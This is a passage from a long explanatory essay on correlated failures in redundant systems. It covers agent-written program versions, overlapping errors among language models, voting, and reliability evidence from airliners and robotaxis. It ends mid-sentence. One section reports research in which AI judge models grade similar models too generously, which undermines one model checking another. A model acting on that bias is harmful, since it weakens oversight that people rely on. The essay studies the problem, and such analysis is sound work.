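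Most of the joint failures arose from one geometric calculation. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three. Many programs instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points and can be much larger. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0,0), (10,0) and (5,1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the permitted radius is 6, the faulty programs wrongly report that the points don't fit.

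The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different agent systems, although these differences were supposed to provide diversity. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so their failure correlation is 1. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems in which both programs failed at least once.

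Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. They did find one real ambiguity, over how to measure an angle near the limit of the comparison routine's precision. The circumcircle mistake is different, because the specification requires a circle that contains the points and the programs calculate a different circle. A clearer specification might have helped the agents avoid the mistake, but it looks more like a common misconception than a gap in the requirements.

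Ron and colleagues also simulated a two-of-three vote for all 17,296 possible triples. The table compares their results with Knight and Leveson's from 1986. The last two figures for Knight and Leveson, and the product-rule figure for Ron and colleagues, are calculated from the published failure counts.

| Per million inputs | Knight and Leveson, 27 student programs | Ron and colleagues, 48 agent-written programs |
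|---|---|---|
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures of one version | 702 | 387.44 |
| Inputs with joint failures | 1,255 | 429 |
| Mean failures of a voted triple | 37 | 130.99 |
| Same figure under the product rule | 1.1 | 0.3 |

The agents wrote better programs than the students, but their voted triples were worse on average. Voting reduced failures nineteenfold for the students in 1986 but only threefold for the agents in 2026. The comparison is not exact, since the two experiments generated their random inputs separately, but the reason for the difference is fairly clear. The students' joint failures were spread over many small groups of programs, while the published counts for the agents fit one block of about 18 programs that all fail on the same 419 inputs. Voting can't correct those failures when two of the three programs come from that block.

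Hardly any triples therefore had a failure count near the average of 130.99. No failures occurred in 11,844 of them, or 68%, and the other 5,452 failed on about 416 inputs each on average. Ron and colleagues present the triples without failures as evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful. But 10,296 of these contain at least two of the 27 programs that never failed, which would outvote any third program. Success depends on the failures falling on different inputs only in the 7,000 triples with fewer than two such programs, and 1,548 of those, or 22%, had no failures.

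Voting still helps a buyer who can't tell the good programs from the bad ones, since it cut the worst result from 10,469 failures to 419. But if a triple passes a million inputs without a failure, this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure probability is below about $3\times10^{-6}$ per input. At that limit, a triple that ran once a second would fail about once every four days. Having more successful triples doesn't lower the limit, because they all ran on the same million inputs.

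### Voting on contest problems

Results from one specification with one notorious trap may be unrepresentative. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming-contest problems, twelve language models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They left out problems so easy that nearly all programs would pass or so hard that nearly all would fail. They also discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests.

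For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail $F_i$ and $F_j$ of $T$ tests, the expected overlap is $F_iF_j/T$. For example, two programs that fail three and four of ten tests would share 1.2 failures on average by chance. The actual overlap exceeded the expected overlap by an average of 2.04 standard deviations on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. About two thirds of the pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance.

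This calculation treats all tests as equally hard, so part of the excess comes from differences in difficulty. Nogueira and colleagues list this as a limitation of their study. The cause of a joint failure matters little for a redundant system, because the harm is the same whether the input is hard or the programs share a peculiar mistake.

They then measured how much of the possible benefit a majority vote delivers:

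$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{\text{reliability with voting}-\text{reliability of one program}}{\text{reliability under independence}-\text{reliability of one program}}.$$

Reliability here means the chance of passing every test for a problem. It was 0.88 for one program, 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. The gain from voting was 0.43 of that expected under independence with three programs and 0.44 with five. The absolute figures need some caution because, by the paper's counts, only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test. The difference between 68% and 0.88 may come from how the results were averaged.

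| How the programs in the vote were chosen | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

Using different models mattered most, and changing the prompt mattered very little. GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most diverse combination, scoring 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS scored 0.98 alone and 0.97 in its most reliable combination, with GPT-4.1-mini. Sha's argument for one good version has some force here, because a buyer can identify the stronger model by testing both on the same problems.

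Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged in it. Programs with different patterns of failure may look diverse in a small test but still share a weakness. The twelve models did not include the largest available in 2026, and the stronger ones shared fewer failures with other models. But multiple programs from one strong model still tended to fail together.

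### Pairs of human and AI programs

Almeida and colleagues are more optimistic about diversity. They used three small tasks from an online programming contest, with thousands of programs that people had submitted before AI models were in common use, and added 24,800 attempts per task from fourteen AI models. They studied one-of-two systems and measured the gain from the second program, which is the average failure probability of one program divided by that of a pair. If two programs fail independently with the same probability $p$, the gain is $1/p$.

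| Task | Mean failure probability of one program | Gain, two human programs | Gain, two AI programs | Gain under independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3n+1 | $10^{-4}$ | 168 | 3,345 | 10,000 |
| Factors and Factorials | $10^{-5}$ | 2,093 | 1,206 | 100,000 |
| Factovisors | $10^{-5}$ | 212 | 119 | 100,000 |

For pairs drawn from a single pool of AI programs, the results agree with those of Nogueira and colleagues. A second program helps, but far less than it would if the two programs failed independently.

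The two studies differ on how much programming language matters. Nogueira and colleagues found a modest effect, and the same mistake appeared in all three languages in the repeat of the launch experiment. Almeida and colleagues report that pairing AI programs in C++ and Java on the 3n+1 task gave a gain of 44,378 at a failure probability of $5\times10^{-5}$. Independent failures would give a gain of 20,000, so these pairs failed together less often than the product rule predicts.

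Some pairs of one human and one AI program also failed together less often than independence would predict. The 3n+1 task shows how this can happen. The program receives two numbers and must find the longest sequence of a certain kind that starts from any number between them. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, people's programs failed about 43% of the time, while programs from commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. Exactly 3,725 of the inputs have the larger number first. Presumably, many of the people's programs relied on the smaller number coming first, and most of the commercial models' programs did not. Littlewood and Miller's model requires this kind of difference for a negative covariance.

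The extreme gains are much less informative than they look. Almeida and colleagues report results at mean failure probabilities as low as $10^{-7}$, although a program that fails just one of 5,000 tests has a failure probability of $2\times10^{-4}$. The lower figures are averages over pools in which nearly every program passed every test. If one program in a pool of 2,000 fails a single test and the rest pass them all, the mean failure probability is $10^{-7}$. A random pair fails only if both draws pick the faulty program, so the calculated gain is 2,000, the size of the pool.

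Almeida and colleagues warn that a single remaining type of fault can inflate the gain when few faulty programs are left. They describe a gain of 2.9 million from pairing human programs with smaller models' programs as deceptive, because nearly all the reliability comes from the human program. The models may also have seen these old contest problems in training. The more moderate results are better evidence. On Factovisors, at a failure probability of $10^{-5}$, pairing a human program with an AI program gave a gain of 407, about twice the gain from two human programs and more than three times the gain from two AI programs.

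### What is left after the common mistakes are repaired

All these experiments found dependence between separately written programs, but diversity still usually reduces failures. The size of the reduction depends on the task and on who or what wrote the programs. In the launch experiments, the reduction was nineteenfold for programs written by students and threefold for those written by agents, so neither figure can safely be applied to another system.

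Applying these figures to a failure rate near $10^{-9}$ per hour would be even less safe. If developers repaired the circumcircle mistake in the 48 agent-written programs, and if that mistake accounts for the common block of 419 inputs, at most about ten of the 429 joint failures would remain. Any estimate of dependence among the repaired programs would be based on those ten. Another round of repairs might leave none. The programs would then be better than any in these experiments, but testing them on a million inputs would no longer show whether their remaining failures overlap. Butler and Finelli described this limit for all such experiments.

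## How much the errors of AI models overlap

An AI model can be a redundant component by answering questions or carrying out tasks directly, instead of writing a program for them. The overlap in the models' errors is then easy to measure, because public leaderboards already hold hundreds of models' answers to the same questions. Some researchers count all joint failures, where two models are both wrong on the same question. Others count only the joint failures in which both models give the same wrong answer. The difference matters for a two-of-three vote, because a wrong answer wins only if at least two models give it.

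### Agreement on the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses answers from two leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Stanford's Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). On Helm, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for models choosing at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

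On Helm, more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. In the fitted regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions both get wrong. This rises to about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, while coming from the same company adds only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, a shared company or base architecture adds seven or eight points, and higher accuracy in both models adds about five. Suppliers' names can also be a poor guide to how much models' errors overlap. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

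The rate at which models agree when both are wrong doesn't show how often they fail together. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and, when both are wrong, give the same answer 60% of the time. If they fail independently, both are wrong on 4% of questions and share a wrong answer on 2.4%. If both are instead wrong on 15%, they share a wrong answer on 9%.

Random choice is also a weak baseline, because the wrong options in an exam are rarely equally tempting. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and the other two attract 15% each, two models that choose independently will agree on $0.7^2+0.15^2+0.15^2=53.5\%$ of the questions they both get wrong. Much of the agreement on Helm could come from tempting options, though a vote among models would still select the tempting wrong answer.

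Overall agreement, counting right answers too, is misleading for a different reason. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time are both right on 81% of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure agreement beyond what the models' accuracy would produce:

$$\text{CAPA}=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

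Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the average probability that the two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities each assigns to the options. The expected agreement $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. CAPA, short for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, is zero for such an independent pair and can't exceed one. Two models that are right half the time on ten-option questions would agree on about 28% by chance, so if they agree on 50%, their CAPA is 0.31.

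Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains much of the trend. Errors were common in tests like these, and two of the models they cite scored 41% and 51% on part of MMLU-Pro.

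Shared mistakes also weaken a system in which one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models because it accepts any wrong answer that it would also have given.

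### Choosing models that fail differently

A developer who wants diverse models needs a way to identify them before deployment. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to use ordinary writing to predict how much models' errors overlap. They tested 38 models, or 703 pairs, on ten benchmark families, from school arithmetic to expert-level questions, and each model answered every question five times.

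Their overlap measure is the share of answer pairs with the same wrong answer, among all pairs in which at least one model is wrong. If models $i$ and $j$ are wrong with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, the expected value under independence is

$$\frac{p_ip_j}{p_i+p_j-p_ip_j}\,\bar h,$$

where $\bar h$ is the probability that two wrong answers to a question coincide, estimated from the other 36 models. This baseline allows for tempting options. Tieman and Markou then rescale the excess over it in the same way as CAPA, so that zero means no more overlap than expected.

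To predict this excess, Tieman and Markou had each model write 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses in pairs. A compression program saves space by finding repeated patterns, so two texts that shrink more together than separately have patterns in common. They then removed the part of the result that came only from how often each character appeared, which left a measure of how differently two models put text together.

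Model pairs in the least diverse band had an average excess overlap of 0.167, compared with 0.086 in the most diverse band. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, $\bar h$ is 0.5 and their errors are independent, they would give the same wrong answer in 5.6% of the cases where at least one is wrong. An excess of 0.167 raises that to 21%, and an excess of 0.086 raises it to 14%. How much the responses differed in meaning, which is easier to measure, had almost no effect on the excess overlap.

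After allowing for accuracy and meaning, more diverse pairs of models tended to share fewer wrong answers. The rank correlation between diversity and overlap was weak (−0.216) but negative on all ten benchmark families. Even the most diverse pairs shared more wrong answers than they would have if their errors were independent. The method could help a developer rank candidate pairs, although Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether a vote among the chosen models works better.

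### Two agents on the same mission

Exam questions are unlike the work developers give to AI agents. Bhardwaj and colleagues, who devised the certificate for chains of components, also tested how much errors overlap on office tasks such as applying a refund policy, checking a transaction limit or including a mandatory disclaimer. In 18,000 missions, one agent, A, handed its work to another, B. Ordinary code, rather than an AI model, checked whether each agent had met its requirements.

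In the main test, agent A always ran Mistral Small. Agent B ran the same model in 6,000 missions, a smaller model from the same vendor in another 6,000, and a model from Google in the rest. The last row of the table comes from an additional test of 1,901 missions, in which A ran Grok 4.5 and B ran Mistral Small. The product-rule column and the last row's phi are calculated from the published counts.

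| Pair of agents | A fails | B fails | Both fail | Product rule | Both fail, as a share of missions where either fails | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90% | 0.92 |
| Different model, same vendor | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 74% | 0.75 |
| Different model and vendor | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79% | 0.82 |
| Grok 4.5 and Mistral Small | 1.7% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 29% | 0.53 |

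When the two agents were copies of one model, both failed on 90% of the missions where at least one failed. Some of this overlap may have occurred because B worked from A's output. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also found strong overlap in two other arrangements, where the agents received the mission separately and never saw each other's work. The missions came from only six generators, so much of the overlap could also come from a kind of task that both agents tend to fail.

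Bhardwaj and colleagues compare the pairs using the odds ratio, which is the odds that B fails when A has failed, divided by the odds that B fails when A has succeeded. The ratio is 1 if the failures are independent. It was 784 for the two copies and 131 or 107 with a different model, depending on the vendor. Using a different model lowered the ratio in all three arrangements. Changing the vendor as well had no consistent effect, although one arrangement showed a small further drop. This is weak evidence against diversifying by vendor, because the experiment had only one replacement model from each vendor.

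The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of changing its ability. A control rules out some other explanations. In one arrangement, two Mistral agents stayed the same while a third agent changed, and the overlap between the two Mistral agents' errors didn't change detectably in any of fifteen comparisons.

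For a redundant system, the joint failure rate matters more than the odds ratio. Pairing a model with one from another vendor, rather than with a second copy of itself, reduced the odds ratio by a factor of seven but lowered the joint failure rate only from 36.3% to 33.1%.

### Why different failure rates distort the comparison

The table also shows that an overlap statistic can rank pairs in the wrong order. Of the three main pairs, the pair from the same vendor fails together most often, but it looks the most diverse because it has the lowest phi and the smallest share of common failures. B fails on 97% of the missions where A fails. B is also a weak model that fails alone on another 757 missions, which lowers the measured overlap without making the pair any safer.

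Phi can reach 1 only if both components fail equally often. If A fails less often than B, its largest possible value is

$$\phi_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_B)}{p_B(1-p_A)}},$$

which is close to $\sqrt{p_A/p_B}$ when failures are rare. Suppose A fails on one input in 100,000 and B on one in 1,000, including every input where A fails. B then adds no protection at all, but phi is only 0.1. If both fail on one input in 1,000 and phi is 0.1, B handles about 90% of A's failures correctly.

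The ratio of joint failures to the number predicted by the product rule has a similar limit, which is one divided by the larger of the two failure rates. The ratio is 2.5 for the two copies of Mistral Small and about 17 for Grok 4.5 with Mistral Small. The second ratio is larger mainly because failures are rarer, which raises the limit. Both ratios are close to their limits.

The odds ratio has no such ceiling, so Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer it for comparing pairs with unequal failure rates. But they warn against comparing the size of odds ratios across very different conditions. The highest in the experiment was about 1,490, for Grok 4.5 with Mistral Small, but that value depends on a statistical correction because Grok never failed alone. A developer can avoid most of these problems by reporting how often each component fails and how often both fail together, because readers can calculate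 every statistic here from those three numbers.

### Questions that defeat every model

With more than two models, knowing how often each pair is wrong together is not enough to determine how often all of them are wrong together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) considers systems that return an answer from one of their models, whether by voting or by choosing the best model for each question. If $\beta$ is the fraction of questions that all the models get wrong, such a system can be right on at most $1-\beta$ of the questions.

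One model of dependence in the paper shows how much the pairwise figures can miss. All $m$ models fail together on a fraction $\pi$ of questions, and on the rest each fails independently with probability $\alpha_0$. Then

$$\beta=\pi+(1-\pi)\alpha_0^m,\qquad \phi=\frac{\pi(1-\alpha_0)}{\alpha},$$

where $\alpha=\pi+(1-\pi)\alpha_0$ is the failure probability of a single model. Suppose ten models all fail on one question in 1,000 and otherwise fail 10% of the time. Phi for any pair is then about 0.009, which looks negligible. All ten fail together on about one question in 1,000, while the product rule predicts about one in nine billion.

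The paper, published in June 2026, reported that 67 models from 21 providers were all wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would be wrong on only 2.3%. All the models tested were also wrong on five of 63 programming problems, and on ten of 79 graduate-level science questions asked without multiple-choice options.

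An audit later found that none of the 17 mathematics problems was a real failure by every model. The project page *CO · FAILURE* (2026), updated in September, attributes sixteen to grading defects and one to an answer that had been cut off. Some reference answers had a form, such as "x=5", that the grading program could not match to any response. After correction, the best model's accuracy was 98.8%, compared with 83.6% in June. There was also no programming problem that every model failed, nor any such case among the 54 science questions that still made sense without their answer options. Every model did fail one of the 124 questions from MMLU-Pro, but the reviewers considered that question ambiguous.

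The correction removes the evidence for a large shared weakness, but it doesn't show that there is none. By the $3/n$ bound, finding no common failures in 330 problems is consistent with a common failure rate of up to about 0.9%. A problem also counts as a common failure only if all 67 models fail it, so one model that solves it is enough to rule it out. Two or three models chosen for a real system could fail together much more often.

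Flawed questions affect the statistics in the same way as a real shared weakness, because every model appears to fail on them. The next table applies the formula for phi to models that fail independently except on the 1% of questions that are marked wrong whatever the answer.

| True failure probability of each model | Measured failure probability | Measured phi |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40.6% | 0.01 |
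| 10% | 10.9% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.91 |

As the models improve, they make fewer real errors, so the flawed questions account for a larger share of the errors measured. Measured overlap therefore rises with accuracy even if the real failures stay independent. This may explain part of the trend that Kim, Goel and their colleagues found, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because a few flawed questions change phi very little when error rates are in the tens of per cent.

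Flaws in test questions are common enough to affect results. A Stanford AI Lab blog post reports that as many as 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, contain errors. After researchers revised the questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-last to second place in the ranking. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 MMLU-Pro questions. On each of seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, which the paper attributes to flaws in the test.

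Human ratings can cause a similar problem. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and found that the models' deviations from a human rating were strongly correlated. Some of that correlation is automatic because the deviations are measured from the same human rating, so if the rater was too generous, every model appears too harsh.

### A vote on nine chemicals

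Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested a redundant system directly. Three models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and listed a substance's official hazard statements. The models' lists were then combined by vote, keeping each statement that a majority reported. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the agency's record.

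The test covered nine substances, with ten runs each. No model failed on the two substances that have a single hazard statement. The results for the other seven were:

| Component or system | Failures |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Vote among the three | 1 of 70 |

The vote was far better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best. Tunctürk and colleagues estimate the vote's overall failure probability at between 1.2% and 5.0%, and GPT-5-mini's at between 0.05% and 3.6%. These ranges reflect different prior assumptions and don't include all the sampling uncertainty. Voting would have protected a developer who had picked Qwen, but it would have brought no measurable benefit to one who knew in advance which model was best.

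Tunctürk and colleagues allow for shared failures with a common-cause factor, but the runs provide almost no information about overlap. If Gemini and Qwen failed independently, both should have failed in about three of the 70 runs. Any such run would also have made the vote fail, so there was at most one. This shortfall could easily be due to chance, because the failures were clustered by substance. Gemini's all came from one substance and Qwen's from three others. If Gemini's difficult substance had been picked at random from the seven, it would have missed Qwen's three 57% of the time. Tunctürk and colleagues accordingly put the effective sample size between nine and 267.

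### From common errors to rare ones

Most failure rates in these studies are between about 1% and 50%. Severe failures in a safety-critical system would have to be far rarer, perhaps one in 100,000 demands or less. Applying the measured overlap to such rare failures assumes that they overlap as much as common ones, but there are reasons to expect either more overlap or less.

One reason to expect more overlap is that models learn from similar material. *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026) attributes correlated errors to overlapping training data and similar training objectives, which give different models the same blind spots. A situation that is almost absent from one developer's data may be almost absent from every developer's. Mistakes peculiar to one model may also be easier for developers to correct than shared ones, because comparing models exposes them. Knight and Leveson suspected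 that testing may similarly remove individual slips from programs but leave common misconceptions.

The formula for phi shows that the overlap between two models' errors can go from undetectable to severe as training removes their separate failures, even if a weakness they share does not change. Suppose the shared weakness makes both models fail on one input in 100,000. While each model also fails separately on 10% of inputs, phi is about 0.0001, too small for anyone to notice the weakness. If training reduces the separate failures to one input in 1,000, phi rises to 0.01, and about nine in ten joint failures come from the shared weakness. Once separate failures are as rare as the shared ones, phi is 0.5.

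Attackers could also exploit the errors that models share. *Consensus is Not Verification* compares these errors to adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool one model that often fool others too. An attacker who can try many inputs can search for a rare joint failure instead of waiting for one to occur by chance.

Some of the overlap on benchmarks, however, comes from the exams. Tempting wrong options and faulty answer keys make models appear to fail together, and a deployed system may face neither. Models also usually choose words partly at random. If a rare failure comes from one model's unlucky choice, there is little reason to expect another model to make the same choice on that input. The corrected results for the 67 models are compatible with this more optimistic view, since they include no mathematics problem that every model got wrong.

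The finding that more accurate models make more similar mistakes seems to favour the pessimistic view, but it compares better models with worse ones rather than the common and rare errors of the same models. The slight increase in similarity that Goel and colleagues found on harder questions doesn't settle the matter either, because hard exam questions are ones that many models get wrong.

The pessimistic argument depends on how large the shared weakness is, and measuring phi at an error rate of 20% can't show that. Two pairs of models with nearly the same phi on a benchmark could differ a thousandfold in how often they fail together after their common errors have been corrected.

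Measuring the overlap of rare failures directly would take a much larger test with a more accurate answer key. A model that fails once in 100,000 questions would fail an average of 0.14 times on the 14,042 questions from Helm. Collecting a hundred of its failures would take about ten million questions. If 1% of those questions had faulty answer keys, researchers would have to find the hundred real failures among about 100,000 false ones.

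## What the records of deployed systems show

A fleet in service accumulates operating hours far faster than any laboratory. If 10,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year, they fly 30 million hours in total, which is enough to support a claim of $10^{-7}$ failures per hour at 95% confidence if no failures occur. Supporting $10^{-8}$ would take ten failure-free years, and $10^{-9}$ would take a century. So a large fleet's record can demonstrate ultra-high reliability near the lenient end of the band, if all the aircraft carry the same system and conditions stay the same.

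But this evidence is collected on flights carrying passengers. If the flight-control system in this fleet actually failed once in ten million hours, it would cause three crashes a year on average, and airlines would learn the failure rate from those crashes.

The first passengers take the greatest risk, as Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, shows with invented figures. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most $10^{-7}$ per flight, and the other 10% prove much worse, at $10^{-2}$. Somebody who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is accepts a risk of up to

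$$0.9\times10^{-7}+0.1\times10^{-2}\approx10^{-3}.$$

A model as bad as that would almost certainly crash within its first thousand flights, so a record of safe operation soon rules it out. A model with an accident probability of $10^{-5}$ per flight is much harder to detect. Although it is a hundred times worse than its certificate implies, it has a 90% chance of completing its first 10,000 flights without an accident.

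### Airliners with computer flight control

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument after twenty years and found its basic message still valid. The argument limits what anyone can claim about a specific system before it has operational experience. They clarified that they had only shown how much evidence each claim needs, although other authors often credit them with a fixed ceiling, such as a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ on demand. The ceiling depends on the system and moves as technology changes.

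They were disappointed by how little the industry had learned from two decades of software in service. For instance, nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Meanwhile, some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed to fail on one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million at Sizewell B.

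The original dispute centred on the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988. The aircraft is fly-by-wire, meaning that computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) reports that the A320 family had several accidents in early service but eventually demonstrated a low accident rate. Airbus claimed that software had directly caused none of the accidents. It is arguable whether software "directly" causes a crash when the crew misunderstands what the automation is doing.

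Littlewood quotes Shooman's estimate that aircraft software in general has about $10^{-7}$ failures per hour for each system. This rate is at the edge of the ultra-high reliability band and a hundred times higher than $10^{-9}$. Littlewood stresses that the estimate comes from experience in service, so it was not available when regulators certified the aircraft. He also warns that the success of some large programs doesn't show that the next one will be as good.

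These records can yield a figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour only as an average across an aircraft's critical systems. If whole aircraft suffer about one catastrophic failure in ten million hours, dividing that rate by a hundred, as the regulators do, gives one in a billion hours for the average critical system. Littlewood uses this division to explain why the target isn't absurd. But one flight-control program could account for half of all the failures, at $5\times10^{-8}$ per hour, without changing the aircraft's total.

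### Downer's explanation for safe airliners

Airliners have nevertheless become much safer. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) puts the risk of death at one per 13.7 million passenger boardings in 2018–2022, compared with one per 350,000 in 1968–1977. It's puzzling that manufacturers seem to achieve ultra-high reliability so regularly if nobody can verify it in advance.

In *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist of technology at the University of Bristol, argues that tests and calculations cannot by themselves produce such reliability, because they never represent the real world perfectly. Engineers can overlook many rare combinations of events without much harm if the target is one failure in 10,000 hours, but if it is one in a billion hours, a single combination that nobody thought to test may be enough to miss it.

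Downer's earlier paper, *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), details three practices that make up for what tests miss. Airlines fly huge numbers of similar aircraft, which exposes rare problems. Investigators study each accident closely, and manufacturers correct the design. Manufacturers also change designs slowly, so old lessons still apply to new models. For example, after two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had concentrated at the corners of the windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

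Downer argues that a regulator assessing a new airliner relies mainly on the service record of its predecessors. He considers the official calculation closer to an insurer's estimate from past claims than to the prediction from tests it appears to be. This approach works as long as the new aircraft closely resembles the old ones.

Concorde is Downer's example of an airliner that did not. It had a new wing shape, new alloys and an unusually high cruising altitude. The fourteen that entered service made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Boeing 737s made about 232 million flights over the same period. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners. A single crash is weak evidence for that, because if conventional airliners crashed once in a million flights, an equally safe Concorde fleet would still have had about a 5% chance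 of a crash in 50,000 flights. It is clearer that 50,000 flights were too few to show that Concorde was ultra-reliable, whatever their outcome.

Critics of this scepticism, such as Vincenti and Constant, reply that engineers want things that work rather than certain knowledge, and that most of what they build does work. Downer answers that a claim of one failure in a billion hours is a claim to near certainty, so even small doubts about the tests matter.

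The A320 is a better reply. Downer says fly-by-wire was not really new to airliners, because military aircraft had used it for decades, but he also says that military aircraft are orders of magnitude less reliable than civil ones. Engineers could learn from the military record how fly-by-wire goes wrong, but not that it fails less than once in ten million hours. The A320's own programs were also new. Downer cites Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers considered the move to composite materials radical too. Redundancy, analysis and careful development must therefore have contributed a good deal to reliability before the civil record existed.

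This reply weakens Downer's account of how engineers achieve reliability, but not his account of how they know a system is reliable, because nobody in 1988 could have confirmed the A320's eventual failure rate. Downer himself calls rigorous analysis vital in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, an essay on the panel that blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024.

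The 737 MAX also shows that an inherited record is weak evidence about a part that has changed. The 737 family had made hundreds of millions of flights when Boeing added a new flight-control function to the MAX. That function contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which Downer blames on avoidable design shortcomings. The earlier flights were evidence about the airframe, but none of them used the new function.

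### Robotaxis and 275 million miles

Road deaths are frequent enough for a large fleet to reach a useful amount of exposure within a few years. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so they set the failure probability per mile at $F=1.09\times10^{-8}$. Cars that bad must have no more than a 5% chance of a clean record over $n$ miles:

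$$(1-F)^n\le0.05,\quad\text{so}\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)}\approx275\text{ million miles}.$$

This is the $3/n$ bound solved for $n$. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover the distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The relative error of a count of $k$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$, so researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. Human drivers cause that many in 8.8 billion miles.

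Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has now covered about the first distance, 275 million miles. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives a total of 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and a growth rate of about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, the fleet passed 275 million early in July.

However, people have died in crashes that involved Waymo cars. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) describes the only death in the company's crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit the rider and drove off. The June total does not include a later death. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), police in Dallas said another vehicle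 had struck a man and thrown him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane.

The robotaxi doesn't appear to have started either crash, but the national rate counts deaths whoever is to blame. An analyst who leaves these deaths out of Waymo's record has to leave similar ones out of the human record too. If they stay in, the required distance grows. With $k$ fatal crashes, the upper limit on the expected number is the value of $\mu$ that solves

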